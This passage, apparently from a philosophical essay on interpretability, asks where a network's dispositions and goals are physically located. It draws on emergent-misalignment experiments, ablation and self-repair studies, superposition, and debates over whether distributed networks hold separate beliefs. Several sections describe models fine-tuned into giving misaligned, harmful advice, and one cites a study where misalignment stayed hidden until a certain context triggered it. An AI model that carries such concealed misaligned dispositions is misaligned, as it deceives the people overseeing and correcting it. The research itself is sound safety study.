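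A steered model is also a different system from the original. If someone adds the same vector on every run, the vector becomes a fixed part of the model. The modified model may well have a disposition whose basis includes that vector, but that is a fact about the modified model. Large vectors are a further problem because they can push activations to values the network never reaches on its own.

Better evidence comes from checking that the direction is active when the model misbehaves on its own, and then removing it. Nadaf did both on one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activation gave a small group of directions, or subspace, that was similar across four unrelated subjects.

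When Nadaf added this subspace to the original model's activations, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the dose, from 0 to 45.4 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. The highest rate exceeded the 27.7 per cent of the fine-tuned model he used for comparison. But removing the subspace from the fine-tuned model as it answered eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17 to 52 per cent). From the first result alone, one would greatly overestimate how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on the subspace. The remaining misalignment might come from other routes, though Nadaf notes that the removal may have been a weak intervention.

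Timing made a big difference. When he removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell from 27.7 per cent to 0, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5. This shows that the misalignment did not form without the subspace, but not that the subspace is part of the disposition's causal basis in the trained model. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed the ability to portray any bad character.

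Subtracting a direction can also mislead us about what causes a behaviour. Steering a model away from a toxic persona might reduce toxicity by pushing its activations into a region associated with politeness, regardless of what was causing the toxicity. A direction can also be active without any visible effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became much more active although the misalignment score was still zero.

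### What a fine-tuning update contributes

Fine-tuning appears to offer a simple way to locate a basis in the weights. The original model lacks the disposition, the fine-tuned one has it, and the only difference between them is the update. Updates can also be very small. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarize, produced emergent misalignment with updates as small as a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. Such a change has the form

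$$W' = W + uv^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

where $W$ is the original matrix, $x$ is the vector it receives, and $u$ and $v$ are two vectors that training adjusts. The update measures how far $x$ points along $v$ and adds that much of $u$ to the output. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, this requires 10,240 new numbers, compared with 26 million in the matrix itself.

The update makes the difference between having the disposition and lacking it, but it is not sufficient for the disposition, because it only adds some of $u$ at one point in the network. The original model supplies the later layers that turn $u$ into malicious sentences, as well as the grammar and the knowledge of crime. In a network with random weights, the same update would produce nothing recognizable. The update resembles path *a* in the joint network, which makes the difference when engineers add it to path *b*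 but is not sufficient alone.

Nadaf produced misaligned answers by injecting a direction into the original model's activations, without changing any weights. The original model was therefore already disposed to give such answers if something pushed its activations in the right direction. Fine-tuning changed the stimulus required, so that an ordinary question was enough. The weight update is a reasonable explanation of why the fine-tuned model misbehaves when the original didn't, but a poor account of what in the model is sufficient for its misbehaviour.

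Turner and colleagues showed that a tiny update *can* produce the trait when researchers allow nothing larger, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight and may spread the same effect across many of them. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks share this limit. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features whose activity changed most had no apparent connection with alignment, and concerned matters such as the structure of a conversation. However, features for sarcasm and manipulation became more active in all the models, while features for empathetic language became less active.

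Attempts to find the responsible weights in a finished model have had little success. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the trait out, and all of them failed. In one, he subtracted the part of the update that writes to the persona subspace, but that part made up only 0.3 per cent of the update by size. In another, he edited the weights to stop them writing to the subspace. The edited model became misaligned at the same injected dose as before, and about 97 per cent of the activation pattern re-formed inside the subspace he had cleared. However, all three edits relied on the same simple translation from activation directions to weights, which he found overlaps with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict. The results show that he edited the wrong weights, and a compact set of the right ones might still exist.

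Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched among attention heads instead. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they transplanted the output of each of 368 heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards a misalignment direction. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with those of the same heads in the original, and measured the percentage of misaligned answers.

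| Fine-tuned on | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Moving the outputs of those three heads from one model to another, Haseeb and Tahir recovered 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured. This is the best evidence so far that a few components account for much of the trait.

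This result still falls well short of identifying a causal basis. The test used only nine prompts, and more than half of the misalignment remained in the medical model. The search covered only attention heads, so it could not have identified an MLP. More importantly, a head's output depends on earlier layers, so if fine-tuning had changed only those layers, the five heads could have passed on the change with their own weights unchanged. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they have not isolated the responsible weight changes or shown that the five heads form a complete or minimal set.

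Reversing a trait does not show where in the network its causal basis lies. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The second round of training might have removed the basis of the misalignment or added something that masks it. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies hid the misalignment until a certain context brought it back. Such a model still has the disposition, but a narrower range of stimuli triggers it.

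### An experiment that would settle how local a goal is

The obvious experiment is to exchange weights between two networks that differ as little as possible except in their goals. Researchers could make two copies of a network that can find its way around grids. They would train one copy to go to a red cell and the other to go to a blue cell, on grids that contain both, until the two were equally good at dealing with walls, locked doors and other players. They should let training change any weight, because restricting it to some weights would decide in advance where the difference in goals could be. Since both copies started from the same weights, each weight in one would have a counterpart in the other.

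They would then look for the smallest set of weights that encodes the destination. Copying the red network's values for those weights into the blue network should make the blue network go to the red cell, and the reverse swap should make the red network go to the blue cell. They should search for the weights using only open grids and grids with walls, then test the swap with doors, other players and a situation neither network met in training, such as a river with a boat. Swapping random sets of weights of the same size, from the same layers, would show how much of the effect any swap produces.

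If exchanging 1 per cent of the weights redirected both networks in every situation, and exchanging random sets did nothing, the difference between the two goals would be local to those weights. If the redirection grew gradually with the number of weights exchanged, regardless of which were exchanged first, the difference would be spread across the weights. Researchers would then need to exchange patterns of weights, such as the rank-one pieces from parameter decomposition, to test whether the difference could still be separated from everything else. A set that redirected the networks at walls but not at doors would suggest separate mechanisms for the two situations.

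Even a clear result would identify only the weights that make the agent go to the red cell rather than the blue one. To find what is sufficient for going to the red cell, the researchers would also have to replace the weights that the two networks share, a few at a time, and see which ones the agent needs to get there. This second set would probably be much larger, because it would include the weights for reading the grid and choosing a move, which the agent needs to reach any cell. So changing a small part of the network could be enough to change a goal, even if the goal's causal basis took up a large part of it.

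## Backup components and the possibility of several bases

The grid agent might still reach the goal cell after researchers remove the component that normally takes it there. The agent might have two causal bases for its steering, a dormant backup might have taken over, or the component might have mattered less than its output suggested, without a backup taking over. Most research on this problem concerns names and facts, not goals. Researchers call it self-repair when ablating a component changes the output less than the component's direct contribution would predict.

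### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An effect is overdetermined if two causes both operate and each would have been enough alone, as with the two halves of Schaffer's rock. The argument for the Impotence Thesis assumes that sufficient conditions never overdetermine an effect. McKitrick rejects that assumption and adds that worries about overdetermination usually concern separate events, whereas a causal basis is a property of one object.

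Her example of the scale gives only limited support for the claim that a network can have two bases, because weighing 21 pounds entails weighing more than 20, while having path *a* does not entail having path *b*. Schaffer's example is closer to the redundant network, because either half of the rock could exist without the other.

In pre-emption, by contrast, only one of the two causes operates, as when the hammer shatters the glass before the bullet arrives. In the small backup network, path *a* pre-empts path *b* in the same way.

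Someone could instead treat the two paths as a single disjunctive basis, the property of having path *a* or path *b*. The network keeps both this property and the disposition when it loses one path. But the disjunction doesn't identify which path produced the output on a given run. A more abstract property, such as having some part that brings $G$ to the threshold, would cover any number of backups, but it would explain very little, because it does little more than restate the disposition, as "dormitive virtue" restates opium's power to cause sleep.

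### A smaller drop without any takeover

Suppose a component adds 3 to a network's output. A counterweight, which responds to that component, subtracts 1, and a steady path adds 1 regardless of the other two. The output is 3. If the component is removed, the counterweight stops subtracting 1, so the output drops by 2 rather than 3, even though nothing has taken over the component's work.

A second network has the same component and a backup that adds 1 only when the component is missing. Removing the component again lowers the output from 3 to 1.

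| Intervention | Network with counterweight | Network with backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Remove the component | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Remove the component and hold the counterweight or backup at its intact value | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Remove only the counterweight or backup | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows don't distinguish the networks. Holding the counterweight or backup at its intact value shows that a change in it made the drop smaller, but not whether it stopped subtracting or started adding. Removing it from the intact network does distinguish them, because the output rises to 4 without the counterweight and stays at 3 without the backup.

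If the behaviour occurs whenever the output is at least 1, it still occurs in both networks after the component is removed. In the network with the backup, this is a case of pre-emption. In the other, the steady path alone was already enough to produce the behaviour. The component alone was also enough, even after the counterweight's subtraction, so that network has two bases at once. The counterweight is part of neither basis, because it works against the behaviour.

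### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small were the first known example of self-repair in a language model. They copy the right name if researchers remove the usual name mover heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might favor networks with backup components.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, trained without dropout. This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to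 that logit if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

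Late MLP layers also changed. They normally lowered the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of change together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. The contribution of each varied with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the logit.

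They illustrate the difference with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In erasure, $f = -x$. In self-repair proper,

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but with erasure $y$ was zero all along.

The extra contribution from attention layer 20 is harder to classify. A layer contains many heads, so its total contribution could rise because a dormant head became active or because a head stopped suppressing the answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation, and suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might help. In the 1982 sense, the causal basis is the layer that has the effect in the intact network.

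### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which opposes the answer and is one of the two negative name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

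The head suppresses a word only if earlier components have predicted it. Removing the name mover heads weakens the prediction of the right name, so the head suppresses that name less. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect by removing all three name mover heads and recording how each later head's contribution to the right name's lead changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total change.

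Those two heads are counterweights, so this part of the repair is not evidence of a second basis or a backup. The backup heads, by contrast, had no large negative effect on normal runs and began to support the right name only after the ablation. Their behavior is the best evidence here for a dormant component, at least on this kind of sentence.

### LayerNorm and anti-erasure neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text rather than on a single task. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families and found that self-repair was widespread but partial and very uneven. On some tokens, the repair more than compensated for the ablated head, so the model did better without it.

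Some of the heads they ablated had no attention head or MLP after them that could respond. The remaining explanation was LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the answer's logit changes by

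$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. More than half the expected drop disappears, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. This kind of repair is not evidence about how many bases there are.

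Rushing and Nanda also traced repair in the last MLP layer to small sets of neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the subtraction stops too. They call this anti-erasure, and the neurons responsible are also counterweights. In Llama-7B, the single most important neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt, and many others changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out.

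Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name mover heads sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation. These heads also began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name mover heads normally read. So both groups seem to respond to the same stimulus, and something between them normally stops the later group from moving names. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on certain sentences. If the disposition is to complete names in text of all kinds, these heads may well operate in some of its manifestations and so be part of its basis there.

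One tentative explanation for backup components is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves a running guess at the next word. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it signals that it is done. There is some evidence against the hypothesis. For example, some basic heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have replacements.

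### Repair as standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has a single explanation. They claim that the parts of a network that seem to compensate for a removed component were already responding to it in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals this.

They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's activation by a measured dose. If $m$ is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus that on the current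 one, then

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference in the neuron's activation between true and false statements, and $\lambda = -1$ gives the neuron the activation it would have on the opposite statement.

On this scale, an ordinary ablation can be a much stronger intervention than it appears. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$, so setting the activation to zero while the model reads the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -4$. This pushes the model strongly towards "false" instead of just removing the neuron's information.

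Ahmad and colleagues measured how other units contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. They had chosen these units in advance from the weights alone, looking for ones whose output raises or lowers words connected with truth or falsity. They fitted each unit's contribution with a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's support falls. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the unit is a relay, and its contribution rises and falls with the core's support. Of 81 units that the core could affect, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. The ratio might differ in a set of units chosen another way.

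The shape of the response matters because a backup that switches on when the core fails should show a sudden jump rather than a steady change. The researchers fitted straight lines to the responses at three doses, then tested them at two doses in between, where the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation. Simple curves fit even better, so the response is gradual but not exactly linear. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to respond more strongly, which suggests that the coupling is always present in the network.

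One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B shows the pattern. On true statements its fitted line is

$$E = -0.33 - 0.73\lambda$$

The neuron contributes about −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral, and +0.40 when the core has its opposite value. It opposes whichever answer the core favours, so it supports the right answer only after the researchers turn the core towards the wrong one. That switch makes it look like a backup, but it is a clear case of standing opposition, and the paper's argument is convincing for neurons like it.

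It is less convincing for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of two name mover heads and found that seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the others were backup name mover heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported earlier was the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

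A dormant backup can also have a negative slope. In the small backup network, $b = 1 - a$ when $x = 1$, so $b$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $a$ falls from 1 to 0. The sign of its slope would make unit $b$ a counterweight, yet it contributes nothing in the intact network and produces the whole output after $a$ is removed. Similarly, the negative slopes show that the name mover heads inhibit the backup heads. They do not show that the backup heads push against the correct name on normal runs, and McDougall and colleagues found no large effect of that kind. A part that contributes nothing does not operate, so a dormant backup is not operating even while it is being inhibited.

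Other limits are that the response levels off when the core goes far beyond its opposite value, and that the main experiments cover one task. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 per cent of the repair that the researchers audited, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. This may be because swapping an activation does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

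### Measuring release and backup separately

Gupta and colleagues, whose work on compression also concerned the indirect-object task, split self-repair into parts. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose and $H$ the loss that reaches the output. Then

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract, $B$ is the net change in all the other undamaged heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. When they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Release from copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the backup response 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

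So release does not account for everything. But $B$ is a remainder, so it would include any counterweight that isn't a copy-suppression head, such as an anti-erasure neuron. The figure of 0.51 therefore can't be attributed to dormant components alone.

Models in the same family repair themselves differently. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of retrieval from each of six Pythia models. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, copy suppression fell by 0.58 logits. In the 1-billion-parameter model, copy suppression barely changed, but other attention heads added 1.11 logits, more than the loss.

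In that second model, a single head supplied most of the positive response. Holding it at its normal output made the result only 0.10 logits worse. When the researchers also held the copy-suppression heads at their normal output, the result was 0.82 logits worse, about the full contribution of what they had removed. Holding the backup head alone probably had little effect because copy suppression weakens when that head cannot respond. One form of repair can therefore hide another, and a test that blocks them one at a time may miss both.

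Another experiment removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as they do after a full ablation, but backup heads did not contribute more. This suggests that copy-suppression heads respond directly to the retrieval heads, while backup heads respond to wider changes in the network. The GPT-2 small results instead suggest a direct response, because the later heads that responded most tended to be those whose weights were best aligned with the name mover heads' output. The two experiments used different models and methods, so what triggers the backup heads remains unclear.

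In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead was higher partway through the network than at the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression corrects this excess, which would explain why the opposition exists. In the two largest models, the lead peaked at the end, and the copy-suppression heads subtracted much less. If they are right, the repair is a side effect of a correction that the smaller models make on every normal run.

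### Several faithful circuits in one network

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* raises the possibility that researchers could find several different circuits that each reproduce a network's behaviour. This might suggest that the network has several bases, but a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without operating in the full network. In the small backup network, each path reproduces the behaviour on its own, yet only path *a* operates when both are present.

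Different faithful circuits can also share most of their working parts. For example, both versions of the indirect-object circuit include the same three name mover heads. These heads are a better place to look for simultaneous bases than the backup heads, because all three copy the right name on normal runs. To establish that each is a basis, researchers would have to show that it is enough without the other two while the backup heads stay inactive.

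### A test for the grid agent

Suppose that the agent keeps steering after researchers remove component $g$, and they suspect that another component, $s$, is compensating. They should first remove only $s$ from the intact agent while holding every other component at its normal activation, so that further repair cannot interfere. If the preference for moves toward the goal cell weakens, $s$ normally contributes to the steering. If the preference strengthens, $s$ is a counterweight. If it stays the same, this suggests that $s$ is dormant, though $s$ could also be irrelevant.

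They would then remove $g$ and hold everything else at its normal activation. If the agent still steers, something other than $g$ was already enough. If it also steers with $g$ intact and $s$ removed, $g$ and $s$ may be two bases operating at once. If the steering stops but returns when only $s$ is allowed to respond, $s$ restores it. Removing both $g$ and $s$ would not yet be decisive, because a third component might take over.

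Researchers would have to repeat this on different grids, since a component that is dormant away from walls might operate near them. The results would also affect any attempt to remove the goal. A dormant backup doesn't contribute to the agent's present behaviour, but the agent could still be able to reach the cell if the backup were left in place. Removing a counterweight would make the agent more inclined to go there.

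## Weights shared by many behaviours

The same weights can contribute to many behaviours, so removing a component that helps the grid agent reach its goal cell might also damage its French or arithmetic. If weights are shared in this way, it is unclear whether the agent's steering towards the goal cell has a causal basis of its own.

### One basis for two dispositions

Copper conducts electricity when there is a voltage across it, and it conducts heat when one end is hotter than the other. These dispositions have different stimuli and manifestations, but the same free electrons account for nearly all of both. That is why, at a given temperature, metals that conduct electricity better also tend to conduct heat better, in nearly the same proportion (the Wiedemann–Franz law). Copper's electrical conductivity still has a basis even though its thermal conductivity has the same one, because one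 property can meet the 1982 definition for two dispositions.

A manufacturer who wants copper wire that carries current but not heat can't get it by removing the electrons, because the same electrons carry both. Similarly, shared weights are a reason to doubt that anyone could remove the agent's steering without affecting other behaviours, though not a reason to doubt that the steering has a basis.

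### Superposition

Neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, such as city names, date formats and words from programming languages. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues suggested that this happens because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. They called this superposition and trained small networks to find out when it happens. One network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two in partly overlapping directions.

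Three features are enough to show how this works. Give each one a unit vector in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network stores the active features by adding their vectors, and it reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the total with $v_i$. If only feature 1 is active, the total is $v_1$, and the readings are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

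How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of three features is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare features as good candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. This makes it harder to find a goal that a network pursues only on unusual prompts, because the features for such a goal are rarely active and can therefore share directions with the least interference.

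In this example the features share dimensions, but each feature has its own two weights for writing to them. The features share weights when another layer processes the total. If that layer multiplies the total by a 2-by-2 matrix, it uses the same four weights whichever features are active.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that such a network is like a compressed version of a hypothetical larger one, in which every neuron stands for a single concept. The causal basis of each disposition must still consist of weights in the actual network, because a causal basis has to operate in producing the behaviour. The larger network doesn't exist, so it can't provide each disposition with a basis of its own.

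### Computation in superposition

The toy models of 2022 do almost no computing with the features they store. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that takes in many yes-or-no features and computes whether both features in each pair are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A much smaller layer shows how neurons can share this work, although its features enter and leave separately instead of in superposition.

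Let there be four features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, and four neurons. Neuron $k$ receives every feature except number $k$:

$$n_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \neq k} x_i - 1\Big)$$

There are six pairs of features and one output for each pair. The output for features 1 and 2 uses the two neurons that receive both of them,

$$p_{12} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_3 + n_4 - 1)$$

and the other five outputs follow the same rule. When only features 1 and 2 are active, neurons 3 and 4 take the value 1 and the other two stay at 0, so $p_{12}$ is 1 and every other output is 0. When only one feature is active, no neuron responds. The layer fails when three features are active, because all six outputs then rise above 0 although only three of the pairs are present.

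Each neuron helps to detect three pairs, so the side effects of an edit depend on where someone makes it.

| Part removed | Pairs the layer can no longer detect |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron 4 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |
| The weight from feature 1 to neuron 4 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3 |
| The weight from neuron 4 to $p_{12}$ | 1 and 2 |

Two bases can be distinct even if they overlap. The basis for detecting features 1 and 2 consists of the weights from those features to neurons 3 and 4, the weights from these neurons to $p_{12}$, and the thresholds. The basis for detecting features 1 and 3 also includes the weight from feature 1 to neuron 4 and that neuron's threshold. The two bases are distinct by McKitrick's test because a layer could have either without the other.

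### An argument against separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no such things as beliefs. They took no position on whether memory works that way. They also thought the argument extends easily to desires and similar states, so it bears on goals.

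"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" starts from the claim that everyday psychology is committed to what it calls propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs and desires are meaningful states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and each can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want to go to her office both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could take her there, and people assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

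Ramsey and colleagues built a network that seems to have no such states. The network, called Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

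Many of the weights play a part in every answer, and each weight helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur affected a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not match any of the differences to the added proposition.

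Suppose the grid agent has learned two goals, going to red cells and going to blue cells. On this argument, if it stores both goals in the same weights, there may be no fact about which goal made it turn left when a red cell and a blue cell are both on the left.

Frank Jackson, who helped formulate the causal basis thesis, and Ned Block suggested the objection that a belief might be a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation. The network would have this disposition even when idle. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but replied that in a network like theirs, the disposition to produce one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition to produce another. One disposition therefore cannot be active while another is idle.

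Ramsey and colleagues did not give enough evidence for this claim. Copper's thermal and electrical conductivity share a basis, yet copper can conduct heat when there is no voltage across it. Only experiments on a network can show whether one of its dispositions can be removed while the rest remain. Comparing Networks A and B doesn't settle this, because they were trained separately and their weights could differ for reasons unrelated to fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden, discrete way of storing propositions would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they could reasonably ask their critics to find one.

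### The replies

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan, 1995) objects that a representation can be a cause without being a discrete part of the network. Similarly, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in heredity, even though the complicated chemical structure that realizes it may have no special significance in biochemistry. The objection seems right, and it fits the 1982 definition, which doesn't require a basis to be compact. But it doesn't explain how to tell which of two scattered causes produced a particular action.

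Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes and criticizes Andy Clark's proposal for telling which beliefs cause an action without locating any beliefs. On this proposal, a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

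In Stich's counterexample, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Suppose that only the belief about the train led him to this conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train was not a cause.

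The case has the same structure as the small backup network, with the train as path *a* and the hotel as path *b*. The solution there was to remove one path while preventing the other from responding. For Clouseau, that means removing one belief while keeping the other unchanged, which is possible only if the two are separable. Clark's test therefore can't replace a search for separable causes.

In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark also argues that a good higher-level description can group together physically different mechanisms, so words like "belief" can be useful even if they do not pick out discrete internal states. This helps explain why it can be useful to say that an agent has a goal, but not which of two goals turned the agent left.

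Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which a single representation, spread over the network, can be gained or lost by itself. One reply is that no part of their network is really both discrete and distributed. Even if so, that is not true of every network. In the 2-by-2 matrix that handled both grid prompts and rhymes, the pattern for grids was spread over all four weights, yet removing it left the rhymes unchanged.

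Stich later gave up part of the original conclusion. He came to think that even if everyday psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, it does not follow that beliefs do not exist, and that the claim that they do not exist is probably neither true nor false. So if Ramsey and colleagues were right about how networks store information, an agent might still have goals, but the goals would not be separately active causes.

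### How much interference remains

The matrix example works because its two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. A plane can have at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and the space defined by Network A's four hidden units can have at most four. Network A had to classify 16 propositions, so its representations of them could not all be perpendicular. Because of the resulting interference, part of the argument still holds.

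The size of the problem can be calculated for the plane with three features. Suppose that someone deletes feature 1 by removing the part of every stored vector that lies along $v_1$. Feature 2 used to read 1 when it was active alone, and now it reads 0.75. The same happens to feature 3. In general, deleting one direction reduces the reading of another feature by $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, and $n$ greater than $d$, the average of this loss over all pairs cannot be less than

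$$\frac{n - d}{d(n - 1)}$$

This gives 1/4 for three features in two dimensions and 1/5 for 16 features in four. For 100,000 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, it gives about 0.0013. The argument from shared storage is therefore much stronger for networks as small as Network A than for language models.

However, some features could lose much more than the average. Related features may have similar directions, and a feature at 45 degrees to the deleted direction would lose half its reading. Deleting the goal of reaching red cells might then barely affect the agent's French but badly damage its ability to reach blue cells. A goal may also involve many directions. If the features were spread evenly, deleting 77 of the 768 dimensions would reduce the average feature's reading by about 10 per cent.

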